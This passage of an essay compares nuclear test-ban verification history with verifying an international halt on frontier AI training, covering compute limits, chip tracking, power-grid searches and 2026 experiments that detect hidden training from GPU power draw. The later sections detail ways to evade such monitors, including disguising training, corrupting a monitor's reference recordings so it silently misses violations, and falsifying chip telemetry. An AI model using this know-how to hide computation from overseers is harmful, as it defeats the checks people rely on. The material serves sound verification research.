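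Seismology did not fully determine Dean's figure either. Dean argued that an allowance of two or three inspections would amount to one, because the United States would never want to use its last inspection with months left in the year.

The two governments then disagreed about what Dean had said. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept an American offer of two to four inspections, which Dean denied making. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that no interpreter was present, although Dean's aide confirmed the higher figures. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven inspections, and the bargaining stalled there.

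The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose 35 events a year remained unidentified, the number that would justify seven inspections under the one-in-five formula, and inspectors chose among them at random. A secret test would have a 20% chance of being inspected with seven inspections and about a 9% chance with three. If three of the 35 events were secret tests, the chance of inspecting at least one of them would be 50% with seven inspections and 24% with three. But nothing in seismology makes 20% adequate and 9% inadequate. Daley calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Dean's letter largely supports this.

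Gaps in scientific knowledge still limited what Kennedy could accept. In September 1962 Soviet and American scientists endorsed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", for monitoring a ban. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that the boxes could not replace inspections because scientists knew so little about Soviet earthquakes.

Sykes and Evernden describe another gap in seismologists' knowledge. Seismologists had expected underground explosions not to produce Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground from side to side, but many tests in Nevada did. Because seismologists could not explain these waves in 1963, they could not guarantee that they would tell explosions from earthquakes. They later found that an explosion releases stress already stored in the surrounding rock, much as a small earthquake does. Sykes and Evernden think the world "might well have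 achieved" a complete ban in 1963 if seismologists had done the necessary research in time.

Exaggerated doubts about verification also affected policy. The physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter claimed that a large cavity could make a 300-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test. Sykes writes that this claim was a major factor in the American decision to seek only a limited treaty. Later experiments supported a reduction in apparent size by a factor of 70 at most, and only for a very small device.

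The 1963 case is the best argument for the strong claim that better science brings about treaties leaders would not otherwise have made. If American seismologists could have identified small Soviet tests from abroad, the United States would have had little need for the inspections that Moscow refused. But a complete ban would also have ended American underground testing, which the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue. They began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests in August 1963, the month the limited treaty was signed. The Senate approved that treaty by 80 votes to 19, but nobody knows whether it would have approved a complete ban.

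The negotiators concluded the limited treaty without waiting for new research. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused even the two or three inspections he had offered before. The negotiators turned to a draft that the United States and Britain had written in August 1962, and initialled the treaty on 25 July. The Cuban missile crisis had happened between the draft and the talks, and at the end of it Kennedy and Khrushchev had written to each other about making progress on arms control. Kennedy was also more worried about fallout than the people around him were. According to a memorandum of an April 1962 meeting, everyone except the President seemed to think radiation in milk was "no real problem".

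Verification did determine which tests the treaty banned. Leaving out underground tests had serious consequences. The National Security Archive observes that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

### From signature in 1974 to ratification in 1990

Seismologists had little to do with the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 treaty. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had failed to agree on missiles and wanted something to sign at their Moscow summit. The head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150, after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. According to van der Vink and Paine, stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any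 of the three limits.

The Nixon and Ford administrations knew that American estimates of Soviet yields could be wrong by a factor of two, and judged that accurate enough. They reasoned that the United States would notice repeated tests above the limit, and that a single undetected one would gain the Soviet Union little compared with what the treaty denied it.

Later administrations were harder to satisfy, even though research after 1974 reduced the measurement error. The factor of two quoted in 1974 was for 90% confidence, which van der Vink and Paine equate to a factor of about 2.5 at the 95% level that seismologists used later. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In June 1988 the head of the arms control agency told Congress that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He said the United States could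 not yet do this and gave that as the reason for calling Soviet violations likely, thereby treating uncertainty about a measurement as evidence of guilt.

Honest doubt helped delay ratification of the 1974 treaty. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, and some senators said they were worried about measuring Soviet tests. But presidents had other reasons for holding the treaty back. Carter wanted a complete ban, and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he feared opponents would attach conditions that would rule one out. Reagan and Bush opposed tighter limits and insisted on improving and ratifying the treaty before even discussing them.

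Some officials also had an interest in prolonging the doubt. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted, but by then it had invaded Afghanistan, and Washington decided that new US export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed a network of 12 stations inside the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. Frank Gaffney, who had worked on nuclear policy at the Defense Department, wrote openly about the motive after leaving in 1988. The more time people spent on monitoring methods that were useless for a complete ban, Gaffney wrote, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one.

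The Senate finally consented to the treaty on 25 September 1990, after the two governments had added new verification rules. Panofsky, in *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, judged that the rules met the standard of adequate or effective verification but would cost a significant fraction of what the tests themselves cost. By then the treaty mattered less, because missiles had become more accurate and military planners had less need for very large warheads.

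Both countries had meanwhile said they were observing the limit, and the evidence fits this. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. The dispute over verification delayed ratification for years but did not stop the treaty from working.

### The talks that ended in 1982

By 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tentatively agreed on much of a complete ban. It would have lasted three years and provided for on-site inspections, an exchange of seismic data and tamperproof stations in one another's territory. Negotiators had failed to agree on inspections and stations in 1963. The talks were suspended in 1980, and in July 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not resume them, mainly citing a lack of confidence in verification. The Geophysical Institute of the University of Alaska also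 cites suspicion that Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit.

In their reply that October, Sykes and Evernden proposed 15 seismic stations outside the Soviet Union and 15 inside. They calculated that, with this network, a muffled test of about half a kiloton would have a 30% chance of escaping detection in most of the country. In the salt deposits north of the Caspian Sea, where large cavities are easiest to build, they did not expect anyone to risk more than 1 kiloton. They concluded that the remaining issues were political.

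Research had also already answered an earlier objection. In 1972 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a list of 25 "anomalous" events, earthquakes whose waves supposedly looked like those of explosions. Sykes and two colleagues re-examined the list in 1976. Most of the original magnitudes had come from only one or two stations, and about half the events looked like ordinary earthquakes once the researchers measured them properly. Love waves and other signals distinguished several more from explosions. The last group, a series of events in Tibet, had begun with a downward movement at several stations, which an explosion cannot produce.

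Sykes and Evernden were at the optimistic end of the expert estimates that the Office of Technology Assessment collected six years later. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, concludes that "political and military judgments" will determine how much risk each nation accepts. Sykes and Evernden, who supported a ban, agreed that seismology alone could not settle that question.

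A better network probably would not have changed the administration's mind. The administration held that tighter limits on testing were against the national interest, which makes B negative. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States also stopped. The administration declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

### The treaty of 1996 and the Senate vote

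Most nuclear powers had stopped testing before negotiations on the 1996 treaty began. In February 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material, and the protests that followed contributed to the closure of the Semipalatinsk site in 1991. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in October 1991, France joined in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed one that September. None of these moratoriums depended on new verification arrangements.

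The National Research Council credits decades of research with providing the technical basis for the negotiations, but notes that the political forces behind treaties are "generally not coupled" with monitoring capabilities. Both observations fit the 1996 treaty. The negotiators used a tested design for the seismic network, but they also banned explosions far too small for the network to detect. The international stations alone would not meet even the American goal of identifying hidden tests of a few kilotons in the places that most worried the US government, so it planned to add its own satellites and stations.

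President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997. On 30 September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, abruptly scheduled a vote. According to Sykes, opponents had spent months preparing briefing books in secret, while the administration had done little to win support. On 3 October *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance.

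Three days later, two scientific societies together representing about 4,000 seismologists responded in AIP's *American Geophysical Union Statement on Monitoring the Test Ban Treaty* (1999). They said they were confident that the world's combined monitoring resources would meet the treaty's verification goals. They thought that only countries with long testing experience could hide a test, and only up to a few kilotons. On 8 October, Lott told the Senate that a country could make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test. Nobody challenged him in the debate, although the largest fully muffled test on record had a yield of 0.38 kilotons. The Senate rejected the treaty that month.

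The press had also reported two suspected Russian tests on Novaya Zemlya that September. Sykes replies that on one of the dates, Norwegian monitoring would have detected an event there as small as magnitude 1.84. An explosion could have escaped notice only if its yield was no more than about one ton, or about 15 tons if the Russians had muffled it.

Sykes had argued for a test ban for decades and was not a neutral observer of the vote, but his explanation of it is hard to dismiss. He thought many senators had already made up their minds, and that the arguments about verification were really about a larger disagreement over what keeps the country safe. The two camps also used different standards for verification, so their claims about it can both be true. The physicist Sidney Drell testified that the United States could detect threatening tests "in time to take prompt and effective counteraction".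 James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, objected that a limit of zero was not verifiable.

Monitoring kept improving after the vote. Richards and Kim (2009), in *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing*, judged that no country could expect to hide a militarily significant test. The United States has still not ratified the treaty.

### Was doubt a real obstacle?

The first premise of the argument for AI verification research is that doubt about verification obstructed test bans. This premise holds best for the years up to 1963, when scientists could not yet verify compliance with a complete ban. Even van der Vink and Paine, who blame later delays on a lack of political will, concede that technical limits "once" seriously constrained progress.

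The premise needs qualifying for later years, because opponents of a ban could raise the standard of verification as monitoring improved. Nancy Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* (1999), which has the same title as van der Vink and Paine's article, follows the negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on significant limits. If Gallagher is right, part of the obstacle was the demand for certainty, which better seismometers could not remove.

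But a pretext can still defeat a treaty. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and an opponent whom no evidence would satisfy can use technical doubt to win over undecided colleagues. Good research makes this harder if undecided senators see it in time. In 1999 the seismologists' statement came a week after Lott had scheduled the vote.

### Did research make the treaties possible?

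The strong claim does not clearly fit any of the three treaties. In 1963 leaders dropped the part the science could not settle. In 1974 they wanted a success for a summit, and in the 1990s the Cold War had ended. The need for tests had also been falling. Spaulding argues that laboratory experiments and computer models have largely removed the need for full-scale explosions, which helps explain why the established nuclear powers have been content to go without them for so long. The years between 1974 and 1982 are the most direct evidence against the strong claim, since monitoring improved while American willingness to accept it declined. The claim's remaining support is Sykes and Evernden's suggestion about 1963, which concerns a treaty that was never signed.

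The evidence is much stronger for the weak claim, that research gave leaders who already wanted a ban a way to have one without relying on trust. Vela's results helped reduce the American demand from at least 12 inspections to seven. The negotiators of 1996 had a network design that scientists had already tried out. Research also helped counter false accusations of Soviet violations, though slowly. In February 1990 the first Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had been too large.

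The small earthquake under the Kara Sea in August 1997 shows the same benefit after a treaty has been signed. The CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain. Seismologists in four countries showed otherwise within weeks, and in November the CIA acknowledged that the event had not been nuclear but would not call it an earthquake. A Russian scientist later told Sykes that such an accusation at the height of the Cold War would have seriously raised tensions.

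Even the weak claim has limits, because states have sometimes stopped testing without agreed verification. The 1958 moratorium broke down within three years, amid American suspicions that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. The restraint that began in the early 1990s has lasted much longer. Monitoring has been far better, which may have helped, but the nuclear powers also had better relations when it began and less need for tests.

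The nuclear record gives good reason to think that funding AI verification research would raise the chance of an agreement once leaders want one, but little reason to think that it would make them want one.

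## What would have to be checked in an AI halt

A test ban forbids one kind of event, an explosion. A promise to stop developing more capable AI is much vaguer, and negotiators would have to turn it into specific rules before anyone could check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft of such rules. The draft treaty starts with the United States and China, and other states could join later.

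### Rules that an inspector could check

The draft limits how much compute a developer may use in training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.

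People could keep using existing models. The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions, such as for medical models or self-driving cars.

By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would start below the state of the art at the time. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because training methods keep getting more efficient. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that set such a limit. MIRI's is the strictest, and two of the others ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP.

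Nobody can count operations from outside a building, so the draft also controls the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Governments would have 120 days to list their clusters and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

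The definition of a cluster has already needed revision. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone might have carried out a banned training run by combining many small clusters, each under the limit. MIRI therefore added a limit on the clusters' memory, which it expects to nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites.

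The draft also restricts research into more efficient training. No physical sensor can detect such research, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### The size of a banned run

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that it achieves 40% of this. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, one chip would need

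10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 29,000 days. A thousand chips would need 29 days. Scher and colleagues get 11.7 days for the same cluster, because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1 kilowatt, or 1.6 kilowatts with cooling, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). A thousand H100s therefore draw up to 1.6 megawatts, about as much as 1,300 American homes.

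This training run would use about as much energy as a 1-kiloton nuclear test releases. Drawing 1.6 megawatts for 2.5 million seconds takes 4.0 × 10¹² joules, and a kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules. The test releases its energy almost at once. In hard rock it registers about magnitude 4.45, a full unit above the smallest magnitude the international network can reliably detect in Asia and Europe, and the waves reach foreign stations whether or not the tester cooperates. The training run releases its energy as heat over a month, and the best record of it is probably an electricity meter that belongs to a utility in the suspected country.

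The table gives the same calculation for other clusters. The last two columns come from Scher and colleagues.

| H100 chips | Power with cooling | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters above this size | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 MW | 7 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 3 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 29 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
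| 100 | 160 kW | 10 months | Day 100 | Becoming quite difficult |
| 16 | 26 kW | 5 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

So a banned run fits comfortably into a cluster that a verifier might not find. As with test bans, a stricter limit means the verifier has to detect smaller violations. A higher limit, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, would be much easier to verify, because reaching it within a year would take about 79,000 chips drawing 127 megawatts.

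### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) divides verification into two tasks. One is to show that declared compute does what its owner says. Under MIRI's draft, that might mean showing that a data centre only ran an old model that month and trained nothing. If the rules also require safety tests, the verifier has to confirm the results.

The other task is to show that there is no large undeclared compute, either in hidden data centres or as unreported work in known ones. An owner of 10,000 declared chips who left a tenth of the chips' work out of the reports could complete a banned run in 29 days. The verifier therefore has to estimate how much work the chips could have done and check that the declared work adds up to that amount.

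Telling training from inference is roughly like identification in seismology, which means telling an explosion from an earthquake. Finding a hidden data centre is roughly like detection, which means noticing that an event happened.

Seismologists can often identify an explosion from the same recordings they used to detect it, and for large explosions they need no help from the country that tested. An AI verifier would do most of the work of identifying computations inside data centres whose owners had given it access. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain that one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another is computing, so checking without cooperation is of limited use. Cooperation mattered for test bans mainly when explosions were small or hidden, but for AI it would matter even for the largest data centres.

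A duty to declare chips also makes a violation easier to prove than under a test ban, where an unidentified seismic event may be an earthquake. Under MIRI's draft, an undeclared cluster above the limit is a violation whatever it is running, so an inspector who finds one doesn't have to prove that it was training a model.

The two cases also differ in timing. A nuclear test is over in a moment, though seismic records of it remain, while AI chips stay in place for years and give the verifier many chances to find them. But if the verifier finds them only after a month-long training run, the new model already exists and its owner can copy it.

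Counting chips is closer to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, than to seismology, so seismology is a precedent for only part of verifying an AI halt. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reviews 33 arms control treaties and proposes a new organisation modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The organisation would run a global network, partly inspired by the test-ban network, that continuously collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Anomalies in the data would trigger inspections automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful ally.

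### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six largely independent ways to gather evidence, which its authors call layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
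| Sensors | Instruments measure, for example, power use, to check that the declared work adds up | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
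| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

Baker and co-authors think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. But a state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

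Harack and colleagues similarly rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid progress in algorithms. Such forecasts can still be too optimistic, as Project Vela showed when it took most of a decade to reach its two-year goal.

Baker and co-authors focus on computing runs that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for one month, so their optimism does not necessarily apply to MIRI's limits.

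MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a proposal for checking declared chips by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the recorded work and comparing the results. Inspectors can do this, or attach taps and sensors, only if they know where the chips are. They need other evidence to find hidden chips.

### Finding hidden data centres

Sales records are a natural starting point. Scher and colleagues note that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some stage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that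 investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips, although it looked just for large facilities. The records would have to be nearly perfect to rule out a banned run on 1,000 chips, or one in every 20,000 worldwide.

The records are weakest for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the question in its title is unanswered, and Scher and colleagues say smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. That tenfold range is proportionally about as wide as the gap between the American and Soviet earthquake counts in 1959.

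Satellite images work well for identifying large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report on an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

The difference comes mostly from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips has no distinctive exterior.

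The smaller the data centres that inspectors have to check, the more innocent sites they have to rule out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold therefore means checking 20 to 60 times as many sites. The increase is similar in seismology, where, for small explosions, a hundredfold drop in yield means ruling out about 60 times as many earthquakes.

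All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a state hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

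### Searching the power grid

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites if the verifier trusts the data. Parshall examined how well authorities could use data from the American grid to find hidden clusters. A 16-chip cluster draws about 20 times as much power as an average home, so it would stand out on a household meter. It would also look odd on most business meters, because businesses use less power at night and the chips run around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six drew power that steadily.

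Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, from some 4,000 sites at the peak. Parshall estimates each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

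A cluster is harder to notice at a site that already uses a lot of power. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could mask a 16-chip cluster, and asks how many of them inspectors would have to visit at random. If a developer has k clusters, the share of sites that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>

The developer has two years to finish the run, and the inspectors have the same two years to find it.

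| Size of the run (FLOP) | 16-chip clusters needed | Share of sites to visit | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 0.2% | 270 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2.3% | 2,600 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 21% | 24,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 78% | 91,000 |

Parshall did not model MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the last row extends the method to it. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A search on that scale would easily catch the larger runs but would probably miss one just over MIRI's limit. Even the figure for 10²⁵ FLOP rises to about 40,000 if the developer can use the sites that are hardest to search.

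Larger clusters need fewer inspections, because few sites could hide them. Fewer than a thousand American sites could hide 2,048 chips, and 329 inspections a year would probably find such a cluster within two years. But a cluster that size can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in two weeks, so the inspectors might well arrive after it had finished.

The study also assumes that the grid data have not been falsified, and it leaves out power generated off the grid. These assumptions suit a government looking for lawbreakers at home, but a foreign verifier would be relying on figures from the government it suspects. AI verifiers might need tamperproof electricity meters, like the tamperproof seismic stations discussed in the late-1970s test-ban talks, and access to enough of the grid to install them.

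### People who might talk

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and technicians as well as AI researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests giving these workers anonymous ways to report secret projects, searching financial data for signs of chip rentals or hiring, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare secret frontier AI development a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders.

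The chance of a leak grows with the number of people involved. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project. The chance that at least one reports it is then about 95% with 300 participants and 10% with ten. Parshall estimates that one or two full-time technicians could maintain the 130 small clusters needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, although electricians and other workers might also notice something unusual. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a large secret programme than one barely above MIRI's limit. A state that punishes leakers severely could also reduce the chance of a leak.

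### Tracking new chips

Verifiers would have a much easier time with chips that haven't been made yet, because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Besides Nvidia and TSMC, which dominate it, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three factories can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips.

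The draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such a system would work today, and that secret factories for frontier AI chips are not feasible because they would have to be so large and complex. Scher and colleagues caution, however, that China is building its own supply chain.

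This could turn the search for hidden chips from a permanent task into one that mostly happens when the treaty begins. Seismologists don't have this advantage, because a country can prepare a new secret test at any time. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if its owners could not add to it. But a thousand of those chips could complete a banned run in a month.

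## Experiments in telling permitted from prohibited computing

Once inspectors know where a data centre's chips are, they still have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Several research groups worked on this problem in 2026. Some measured chips' electricity use, some repeated part of the reported work to see whether the results matched, and one designed a device that records a data centre's network traffic.

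### Electrical signals from a single chip

A chip training a model repeatedly runs the model on some examples, works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. Inference skips the last two steps. The update moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update is the most distinctive feature of training.

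For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. For part of the time it did what an operator might declare to inspectors: reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. Kimpson's software learned what the current looks like during this declared activity, without any examples of training, and flagged any five-second stretch that looked too different. To avoid reacting to one odd stretch, the software raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive overlapping stretches.

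The software flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 training episodes, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within permitted inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as caught because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

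On the software's scale of how unusual the current looks, permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the ranges overlapped slightly. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined state would adapt its disguises.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did ordinary non-AI work, and it also flagged a training run that discarded all its updates and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

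### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor depends on its reference, the set of recordings the software uses to recognize declared work. If inspectors forget to record some permitted work, the monitor may fail in an obvious way. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle.

The monitor can also fail silently. Some of the reference recordings teach the software what is normal, and others set the threshold for an alarm. When idle time was missing from the first group but present in the second, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by secretly training a model while inspectors record the reference, and a small amount of training can be enough.

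Inspectors can guard against a corrupted reference by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The blinded monitor flagged only 0.17% of that training, while the working one flagged all of it. But Kimpson also corrupted the reference in a way that passed this check and still hid other training. It is safest for inspectors to control the chip while they record the reference. They would also need to record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

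Seismologists had a milder form of this problem. They calibrated a test site using explosions of known yield, so a false yield for one explosion would have biased their later estimates, but they would still have detected the tests.

### Detectors that learn from examples of training

The alternative is to give the software labelled examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with 930 five-second recordings from an H200, covering 17 AI models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models not in the labelled examples.

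Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%, and made 680 more recordings. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. They added the rule after finding the weakness, so the 98% is not a good forecast of how well the detector would do against a new disguise.

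Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used no extra sensors, only nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, their detector recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They then ran five rounds of attack and defence, using 20 families of disguise. In the last round, the attacker knew how the detector worked, and some training escaped it up to 94% of the time. After they retrained the detector on other attacks from that round, it caught 43% to 87% of the training under a disguise it had not seen.

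Training spread over several chips was easier to detect because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. The detector caught at least 99.6% of it on machines with up to eight chips. This is encouraging because a banned run would need far more chips.

Rahman and Tajdari also point out that physics limits how well an operator can disguise training. Training takes about three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text, and an operator can spread the extra energy use over time but not avoid it. But the chip's owner controls the software that reports the readings and could make them up, so the method needs tamper-proof hardware that does not exist yet. An inspector could avoid this problem by putting their own coil around the cable, but would need access to the building.

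High accuracy on one set of recordings may not carry over to another. Kimpson ran the new recordings through two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught the hidden training but also flagged every permitted stretch of prompt reading. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one hidden training run.

### One meter for a whole data centre

When thousands of chips train a model together, they all pause about once a second to exchange results. The data centre's total power draw should therefore rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts as chips heat up or slow down. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a tone as its pitch changes.

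In tests on simulated data, the method detected training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings when the operator did not try to hide it, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

Only an extreme version of one of the eight disguises tested defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. In small trials, the disguise also forced the operator to use 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. At that rate, a banned run that would take 1,000 chips 29 days would take them 56 to 106 days if disguised, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

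These results come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing has happened, because the energy that a chip uses per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. The declared work cost between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending on the data, and hidden work could cost as little as 0.51. A verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest work. If the declared work is actually cheap, each declared operation leaves enough unexplained energy for

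(2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1

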